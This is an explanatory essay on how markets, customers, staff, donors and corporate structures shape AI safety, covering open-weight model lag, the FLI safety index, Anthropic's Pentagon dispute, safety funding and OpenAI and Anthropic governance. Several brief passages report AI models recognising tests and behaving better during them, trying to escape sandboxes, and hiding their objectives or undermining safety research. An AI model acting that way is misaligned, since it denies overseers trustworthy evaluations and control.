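A cheap competitor can also upset a market without a general crash. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at the time, o1, on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for each million tokens (pieces of words) that R1 wrote, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware could download and run it. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, wiping out almost $600 billion of its market value, as investors wondered whether AI companies would still need so many chips.

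The shock did not slow the industry. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases," and at the end of January the company gave free users access to a new reasoning model. In early February, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans to invest about $75 billion in 2025, and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above the previous year. Investors had worried that cheaper AI would reduce demand for chips, but companies expected it to bring in more users.

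DeepSeek did not raise safety standards either. Cisco researchers tried to trick R1 into answering 50 harmful requests, and it blocked none of them. An early version of o1 answered about a quarter. R1's weights were also public, so anyone could retrain it to remove any safeguards it had.

### How far behind the cheap models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The lag is the time from the first day a closed model on public sale reached a given score on a broad index of tests to the day an open-weight model with the same score became available.

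| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

By December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days because a month had passed since its release. These figures compare only public models. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their real lead may be longer.

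The lag also depends on what is being tested. Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag about twice as long in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Part of the difference may come from timing, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was not out yet. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that models can finish.

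It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag falling from almost 10 months for DeepSeek's V3 model in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. But Raschka's figures show no steady fall, and Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024.

The sooner a cheap rival matches the best model, the less time the company that made it has to charge extra for it. Suppose a new model earns an extra $1 billion a month until a cheap rival matches it. If that takes three months, the company earns an extra $3 billion to help pay for the next model. If it spends one of those months on more testing, it earns $2 billion, a third less. If the rival took ten months, the same delay would reduce the extra income by only a tenth. The example assumes that the rival arrives on the same date either way. But some developers train their models partly on the answers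 of released ones. If the rival can't start copying until the release, the delay holds it back too, and the leader loses much less.

Cheap models put the most pressure on prices for simple work. In *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), executives told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. One investor expected open models to eventually handle 95% of businesses' requests. If that happened, frontier companies would have to pay for their research, including safety research, with revenue from the remaining 5%.

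So far, customers still pay extra for the best models. Anthropic reached its record valuation about two weeks after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI's recent trouble seems to have come more from a disappointing model and strong closed models from Anthropic and Google than from models that are free to download. The lag has been measured, but the claim that it leaves companies unable to afford safety is an inference, and Anthropic's finances are evidence against it.

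### Whether fewer companies would be easier to govern

A slump might still help by reducing the number of frontier companies. Two or three companies would be easier for a government to inspect than ten, and could more easily reach an agreement among themselves. Fewer competitors would also make the race less dangerous, as in Gan's model.

A crash could also give governments more leverage, because a company that needs rescuing has to accept conditions. When General Motors ran out of money in 2009, the US government made its chief executive resign and took a majority stake. But the government mainly wanted to save jobs and get its money back. It held shares until December 2013, and during that time GM did not recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that its engineers had known about for years. A compensation fund later linked the switch to 124 deaths. A government that rescued an AI company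 would have to make safety an explicit condition and send people who could check that the company was meeting it.

The surviving companies might also be harder to regulate. Each would be larger, and a government that depended on two suppliers for its own AI would hesitate to shut one down. A crash also wouldn't remove the open-weight models people had already downloaded, and Chinese developers might keep releasing new ones if their government paid for it.

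Bankrupt companies also leave equipment behind. The telecommunications company Global Crossing listed $22 billion in assets when it filed for bankruptcy in 2002, and the following year a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. Global Crossing's cables stayed in use. AI chips go out of date much faster than cables, but for a few years after a crash, a developer that could not have afforded a frontier company's data center before might be able to buy one cheaply.

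## What customers, staff and funders can change

An AI company needs customers to buy its models and engineers to build them, and donors fund much of the safety research done outside it. All three groups can put pressure on the company without waiting for an accident or a new law. Carmakers have faced similar pressure since the 1950s, and it worked much better once independent testers began to publish crash results.

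### When safety sells

Safety helps sell a product if buyers can see the difference, care about it and are free to switch. Suppose an accounting firm gives AI agents 10,000 tasks a month. One company's agent damages the firm's files once in 1,000 tasks, a rival's does so once in 2,000, and each mishap costs $2,000 to fix. The firm would have ten mishaps a month with the first agent and five with the second, so the safer agent is worth up to $10,000 a month more.

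If the firm can't find out the accident rates before it buys, it won't pay extra for the safer agent, and the safer company gets no reward for its care. Even if the firm knows the rates, it might stay with the worse agent because all its software depends on that agent. And if the accidents hurt strangers, the firm may not care.

### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

By 1955 American carmakers had good evidence about what injured their customers. Researchers at Cornell University had collected detailed crash reports from police and doctors, and found that people thrown from a car were more than twice as likely to be significantly injured as those who stayed inside. Many drivers hoped to be thrown clear because they believed it was safer.

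Ford designed its 1956 models with this research in mind. Stronger door latches and a steering wheel that absorbed some of the impact were standard, and buyers could add seat belts and a padded dashboard for $25. Ford also advertised safety, while its main competitor, Chevrolet, advertised horsepower. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to almost $22 million and set aside a third of it to promote safety.

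Chevrolet began to pull ahead of Ford in late December 1955. A month later Ford's management ordered its publicity staff to play down safety, and by late summer the advertisements did not mention it. Many people in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell," according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements.

Ronan disagrees. Ford's sales fell 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell 26.6%, and Ford's market share rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%. Ford reported that 45% of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered seat belts, while only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. The company needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month. Ronan also repeats an allegation by the safety campaigner Ralph Nader that executives at General Motors (GM), which owned Chevrolet,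 pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes would put people off cars in general.

The sales figures are good evidence that the campaign was not a disaster, but they can't show how many sales it caused. Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had barely changed its own, so Ford might have done worse without the campaign, or just as well. Much of the favorable evidence also comes from Ford. Six out of seven buyers still turned down the seat belts. Nash, a smaller carmaker, had put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 were in use.

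A sizable minority of buyers, then, would pay for safety, and that was enough to influence a competitor. GM had said it did not plan to provide seat belts, but by late 1955 it was offering them as an option. When Ford stopped advertising safety, GM had less reason to compete on safety.

Buyers also had trouble telling a good seat belt from a bad one. The magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956, and two-thirds failed, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options on new cars.

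### Crash-test ratings

In 1979 the US road safety regulator began publishing crash test results for new cars. It crashed them into a barrier at 35 miles an hour, with dummies inside that measured the forces on the head, chest and legs. It later turned the results into star ratings.

Charles Kahane, who worked for the regulator, studied about 400 head-on collisions between belted drivers to see whether the tests predicted real deaths. Comparing two cars in the same collision removes many differences in roads and driving. Kahane (1994) found that after allowing for weight, the driver of the car with the better score was 20% to 25% less likely to die. The risk to belted drivers in head-on collisions also fell by about that much between the 1979 and 1991 models, as test scores improved. Carmakers had other reasons to improve their cars in those years, so the ratings can't be credited with the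 whole drop.

In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, added a harder crash test in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier. It reports that drivers of cars with its top rating are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its lowest rating.

European carmakers reacted quickly when Euro NCAP, a similar program, published its first results in 1997. The Rover 100 got one star out of four for protecting its occupants, and Rover stopped making it within about a year. Volvo earned four stars five months after manufacturers complained that no car ever could.

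Carmakers also designed for the test. In 2012 the insurers' institute introduced a crash test that hits only the outer front edge of the car on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened their cars to pass it. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had top marks on the driver's side, and only one did as well. The institute then began to rate the passenger side too.

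Crash ratings mainly help people protect themselves and their families. Euro NCAP also tested how badly a car would injure a pedestrian, but for years it published that score separately, and carmakers improved it much more slowly than the score for occupants. In 2009 Euro NCAP combined the two, so a car could no longer get five stars if it scored badly on pedestrian protection.

### What an AI rating would measure

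A comparable rating for AI would test every model on the same tasks under the same conditions. It might report how often an agent deletes or leaks something it shouldn't, how often it tries to get out of a sandbox, and how many hours a skilled attacker needs to get around the model's safeguards. Business customers would care most about damage to their own files. The attacker measure is more like the pedestrian score, since it mostly concerns harm to other people, so a rating would probably have to combine the two for buyers to reward both.

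AI is harder to test than a car. A model can sometimes recognize a test and behave better during it, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only then. Companies also replace their models every few months, so a rating soon goes out of date. And Kahane could check crash tests against hundreds of real collisions, whereas AI companies have disclosed only a small number of serious incidents. Without better accident records, nobody can be sure that a model with a high score is safer in use.

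### Grading the companies

The best-known public rating in AI, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades companies rather than models. Seven experts assessed them on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, lets outsiders test models before release and protects whistleblowers. The table compares the grades with those from the previous edition.

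| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F |

Every company did badly on "existential safety," which covers its plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. The best grade was a D+.

The long-term trend is slightly better. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum, lists the first grades, from December 2024: Anthropic got a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a D+ or lower, and Meta failed. The panel has changed since, so the comparison is rough.

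It is hard to find a case where the grades changed what a company did. The best candidate is Meta, which improved by publishing a more detailed safety framework. But the Future of Life Institute notes that several companies updated their frameworks as deadlines approached to comply with new American and European rules, so the rules are a more likely cause than the grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold, yet Anthropic kept its C+ and first place. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the companies' voluntary safety system began to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

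The index also differs from a crash test because most of its indicators concern policies and disclosures, which may or may not prevent accidents. OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment, based on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, and disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July. The Future of Life Institute is also a campaigning group, whereas car insurers have a simpler motive for accurate ratings because they pay for the injuries. One of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could reasonably object to losing marks for declining to do either.

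### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks market pressure on safety is stronger than it looks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and some recruits choose the company because of it. Amodei asks these recruits to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can copy any safety research that Anthropic publishes.

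There is some evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety measures. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind the next May. In the fall of 2026 Anthropic promised to let embedded evaluators into the company, and OpenAI announced its own in November. But governments were asking for safety frameworks too, and the White House accord of September 2026 recommended evaluators across the industry. Amodei's account of the recruits is first-hand, but he is not a neutral witness, and nobody has checked it against the other companies' reasons for adopting these measures.

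Competition can spread retreats from safety as well as good examples. Some of the companies that weakened their promises to pause justified it by pointing to what their competitors might do. Similarly, GM offered seat belts while Ford was promoting them, but had less reason to once Ford stopped.

Critics object that a safety-minded company at the frontier also makes everyone go faster. Amodei accepts the tension, because the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, but being ahead "also accelerates the field."

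Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the first very powerful AI systems cause a disaster, and that each extra year of safety research would reduce this chance by a tenth. If Anthropic's presence makes those systems arrive two years sooner, the chance rises to about 25%. Anthropic's example would then have to cut the risk across the whole industry by about a fifth to cancel the effect. If Anthropic speeds things up by only two months, a cut of less than 2% is enough. Amodei argues that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and that the company has at times given up revenue or much of its lead to keep to it. But nobody can tell from that record how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

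### What staff can do

Staff have influence that ordinary customers lack, because they know what happens inside the company and are hard to replace. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to help the US military analyze drone footage. About a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

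The victory lasted less than seven years, until Google removed the passage about weapons from its principles in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also gradually reversed earlier bans on military work.

Staff also don't all want the same thing. A staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023 brought Sam Altman back, but the researchers who later left over safety did not get the company to change course. There are also few safety staff. Olson (2026) roughly estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. When safety staff resign in protest, the company loses the people most likely to object next time. Recruits may have more influence than employees who leave, because a company that wants to hire them has to offer them something.

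### When the customer wants fewer restrictions

A large customer can create a market for safety. In the mid-1980s, when few cars had airbags, the US government ordered about 5,000 Ford sedans equipped with them. But in 2026 it punished an AI company for limiting what its product could do.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

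That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits. He added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

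Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the US drug regulator. Anthropic feared that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

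Two courts then reached opposite conclusions under different laws. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down Claude once the military had installed it. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

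On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, lawyers writing in Law360 suggest that government contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely (*What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

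The government's side has a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration, says that a company may decline the military's business, but that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. On this view, elected governments should decide what their armed forces do. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which the California court agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work.

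Other AI companies can learn from this that a restriction can cost far more than the contract it applies to. Anthropic could afford the cost, and raised a record sum from investors nine months later, but a company with less money might not risk setting such a restriction.

The two limits were also weaker than they sounded. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used Claude. According to the Future of Life Institute, when journalists asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used it. He also said that such a use would not break the company's rules, because a human had made the final decision.

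### How much money goes to safety research

Donors can fund safety work that customers and companies won't pay for. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders who together gave about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. The table shows the six largest funders.

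| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |

The 2026 total is probably too high. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and some funders pass money to each other. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing $130 million in grants, but it had not published a list of them by November.

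Most of the money also comes from a few people. Cari Tuna and Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz provide most of Coefficient Giving's funding. Moskovitz now also helps finance the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, started. According to a July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation have been giving for a long time, and AI's growing prominence has brought in little money from new funders.

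Governments give less. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has just over £27 million, some of it from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Britain's program on guaranteed safe AI is larger, as is the Canadian and German funding for LawZero.

These sums are small next to what companies spend on AI. Alphabet and Amazon alone planned to invest about $175 billion in 2025, mostly in data centers and chips for AI, or roughly $300 for every dollar on Manifund's list. OpenAI expected to use up about 24 times as much cash in 2026 as all 13 funders expected to give. Neither comparison includes the companies' spending on their own safety research, which they don't publish in a form that can be added up. Any total would also depend on what counts as safety research, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

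*The Non-EA Argument for Increasing Funding for AI Safety* reports the economist Charles Jones's result that even a purely selfish person should give up 1% to 15% of their income for AI safety research. One percent of American national income is about $300 billion a year. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. On that basis, removing a 1% chance of dying from AI would be worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the average American's annual income. The sensible amount to spend is smaller because spending removes only part of the risk. Jones's result therefore depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured.

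### What outside money can and can't buy

Funders can give outside research groups more people and time. FAR.AI, an independent research group, raised over $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant that Epoch, which tracks AI's capabilities, received from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Outside groups can also publish results that would embarrass a company.

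Researchers can do a good deal of safety work without any company's help. They can retrain open-weight models, examine their internal workings and try out new safeguards, and the best of these models are only a few months behind the best closed ones on general tests. Computing power is still a limit, but donors can pay for more.

Donors can't buy access to what a company keeps private, including its unreleased models, its training methods and the agents it runs internally, which is where the Hugging Face breach began. They also can't make a company adopt what outside researchers discover. And if they pay for work a company would have done anyway, the company may spend the savings on capability.

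One donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which frontier companies examine one another's security under independent supervision. OpenAI takes in $20 million in about three and a half hours, so the prize will not persuade it to allow inspections, but the money could pay for inspectors if two companies already wanted to let them in.

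## Changing who controls the companies

Customers, employees and donors can only press a company to be more careful, but the people who run it can order it to be. Their orders depend on what they want and on who can overrule or replace them. Microsoft and Boeing were both ordinary publicly traded companies with the same duties to their shareholders, yet Microsoft became much more careful and Boeing became less careful.

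### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, infected hundreds of thousands of computers running Microsoft software. The research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both to look for another web server. On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates, Microsoft's cofounder and chairman, sent all staff a memo titled "Trustworthy Computing." He told them to choose fixing security over adding features when they couldn't do both.

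The next month Microsoft halted development of Windows so that about 8,500 people could take security training and search the code for flaws. They listed the ways someone might attack each part of the system, fixed the flaws they found, and turned off features that most customers didn't need. Managers had planned on one month, but the work took about two. Microsoft put the cost at around $100 million, roughly a third of 1% of its revenue that year.

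Microsoft then made a lasting change to its process. From 2004 most of its products had to go through a fixed series of security steps, ending with a review by a central security team that could hold up the release. Windows 2000 Server had needed 40 serious security bulletins in its first 320 days on sale, and its successor, Windows Server 2003, needed nine. Outsiders reported 119 flaws in Windows XP within a year of its release, against 66 for Windows Vista, the first desktop version to go through the whole process. These are Microsoft's own figures, and such counts also depend on how hard people look for flaws. Security reviews also missed some flaws. In August 2003 the Blaster worm exploited one that was present even in Windows Server 2003.

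The change also wore off. Microsoft broke up its Trustworthy Computing group in 2014. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's servers, and the next year a US government review board concluded that the company had drifted from what Gates had asked for. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told staff to put security first, as Gates had, and tied part of the top executives' pay to it.

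Microsoft could be careful in 2002 because it had no close rival in desktop software. A two-month pause cost it money, but it kept its lead.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing had a reputation as a company run by engineers. After it merged with its rival McDonnell Douglas in 1997, its managers paid more attention to costs and the share price. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and later ran Boeing, told the Chicago Tribune in 2004 that he had meant to make it "like a business rather than a great engineering firm."

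In 2011 Boeing was about to lose a large order to Airbus, which had put more efficient engines on its A320. Instead of designing a new plane, Boeing put bigger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, and called it the 737 MAX. The engines changed how the plane handled, so engineers added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilots' input. They let it rely on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set off MCAS on two new 737 MAX planes, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

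The House Transportation Committee's final report on the 737 MAX (2020) put much of the blame on financial pressure. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX required simulator training, which gave it a strong reason to present the plane as almost unchanged. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing still assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who checked designs on the regulator's behalf reported undue pressure. In June 2018 a factory manager urged his superiors to stop the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but they kept it running.

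Indonesian investigators also found mistakes by the maintenance staff and crew in the first crash, so Boeing's culture does not explain everything. In the end, the haste hurt shareholders too. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than a second sensor and some training would have. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue the directors, after seeing board papers with little sign that the board had regularly discussed safety.

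A safety committee on the board does little good if the managers below it are still judged on speed. Boeing's board already had such a committee in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise them properly.

Gates could order a halt because he was the founder and largest shareholder, and nobody was going to fire him for it. That is an argument for letting founders keep control, but it holds only while the founder wants to be careful. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to give someone the power to overrule even the founders.

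### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making AI benefit humanity, and investors had no vote. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them and already had a license to OpenAI's technology. Many employees also stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of their shares, which the firing put at risk. If the directors had held out, they would have had full legal control of a company with almost no employees. Altman returned within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

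According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. The episode therefore did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. But a board that wanted to do that would have faced the same staff and investors, who would probably have been less sympathetic if the model was about to make them rich.

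### OpenAI's new structure

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds.

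The committee has this power on paper, but it has to step in to use it. Normally, a group of OpenAI staff assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee also needs to hear about a problem in time. The executives who dismissed safety warnings months before the Hugging Face breach could just as easily have withheld those warnings from a committee.

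Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Two directors are somewhat more independent of the company. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, sits only on the Foundation's board, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

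The Foundation also has a financial interest. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI has been seeking, the Foundation's 26% stake would be worth about $325 billion. If holding back a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose more than $30 billion that it could have given to charity. Its directors could convince themselves that releasing the model would do more good than holding it back.

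### OpenAI puts off its listing

A public company's share price reacts to its decisions within hours, so staying private could leave more room for caution. Altman gave a similar reason in September 2026, when he said OpenAI would delay its initial public offering (IPO) until it could "make confident safety decisions," as Basu reports. Two weeks earlier he had called it an "ill-advised moment to go public," and Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that market conditions were not the reason.

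But in June, before the breach, OpenAI was already considering delaying its IPO until 2027 because Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation, according to Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026). By December it expected to list in the first half of 2027, and investors had shown less interest in its private fundraising than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Safety may have been one reason for the delay, but the delay was also convenient, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would give up for safety.

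OpenAI still faces pressure from investors while it stays private, because it has to persuade them to put in billions. Staying private also lets it delay publishing a prospectus, the document in which a company must disclose its risks to buyers of its shares.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, but its founders thought this was not enough. Anthropic explains that the form allows directors to balance profit against the public interest but does not make them answer to the public. Under Delaware law, which governs the company, shareholders in a listed company can sue over how directors balance these interests if they together hold $2 million of stock, but someone harmed by the company's models can't sue on that ground.

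The public benefit corporation form does protect directors who turn down money. A law professor told the Associated Press that when Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than it was worth, its directors had to accept, whatever they thought of him. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed factors besides price, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) explains. Few such companies trade on the stock market, and the others are far smaller than Anthropic, so there is little precedent.

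Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold the directors to their purpose. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, describes the division of power over the company as follows.

| Who | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors (four of seven) | None |
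| The seven founders, through a special share | 50.1% on other matters, including the other directors | None from that share |
| Employees, through another special share | Only on certain matters | None from those shares |
| Ordinary shareholders | One vote a share, so less than half in total | Yes |

Investors therefore can't vote the founders out or force Anthropic to put profit first. The trust can replace most of the board, and the board can replace the chief executive. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, from a close reading, that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. That gives Anthropic's staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. They might use it better, since several of them publicly supported Jacob Coxon's warning about the race to superintelligence. But they also own shares, and a long delay would reduce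 the value of those shares.

The trust has also lacked a majority at times. In October 2026, one of its four seats on the board was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

Much depends on who the trustees are. The founders helped choose the first ones, and the trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic recently announced that the trustees had picked Ben Bernanke, the economist who ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. He knows a great deal about institutions under stress but is not an expert on AI, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

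Accounts differ on what the trust can stop. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to halt company decisions. A law professor who studied the filing told Stokel-Walker he had seen nothing that clearly required Anthropic to defer to the board on whether to release a model. The trust's clearest power is in Anthropic's safety framework, which *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If their case relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the danger other companies already pose, the board and the trust must both approve it.

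Few outsiders could enforce any of this. An outside investor who thought Anthropic was breaking the trust agreement could go to court only after holding at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year. A fund that bought every share Anthropic sold in its listing would own only about 5% of the company.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026. Its shares, sold at $83 in the IPO, opened at $111.50 and lost more than half of that gain by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A 10% fall in the share price erases about $150 billion in market value, some of which belongs to the engineers Anthropic most needs to keep. The founders will notice such a fall even though they are safe from a shareholder revolt.

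In its unusually frank prospectus, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," and said that people inside the company share this concern. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights more specific warnings. Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong aims could undermine that work or the training of later models. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure how well they follow its intentions. A catastrophe might also cost more than the entire insurance industry could pay.

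Companies have a legal reason to be frank in a prospectus, because investors who have read a warning find it harder to sue later. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus also concern harm to Anthropic. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, compared them with a register of 103 harms and risks from AI. Anthropic mentioned people relying too much on AI only once, and never mentioned workers losing their skills. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic also publish a statement of the risks to everyone else. Delaware already requires public benefit corporations such as Anthropic to report on how they have served the people they affect, but Anthropic's reports describe its efforts more than its results.

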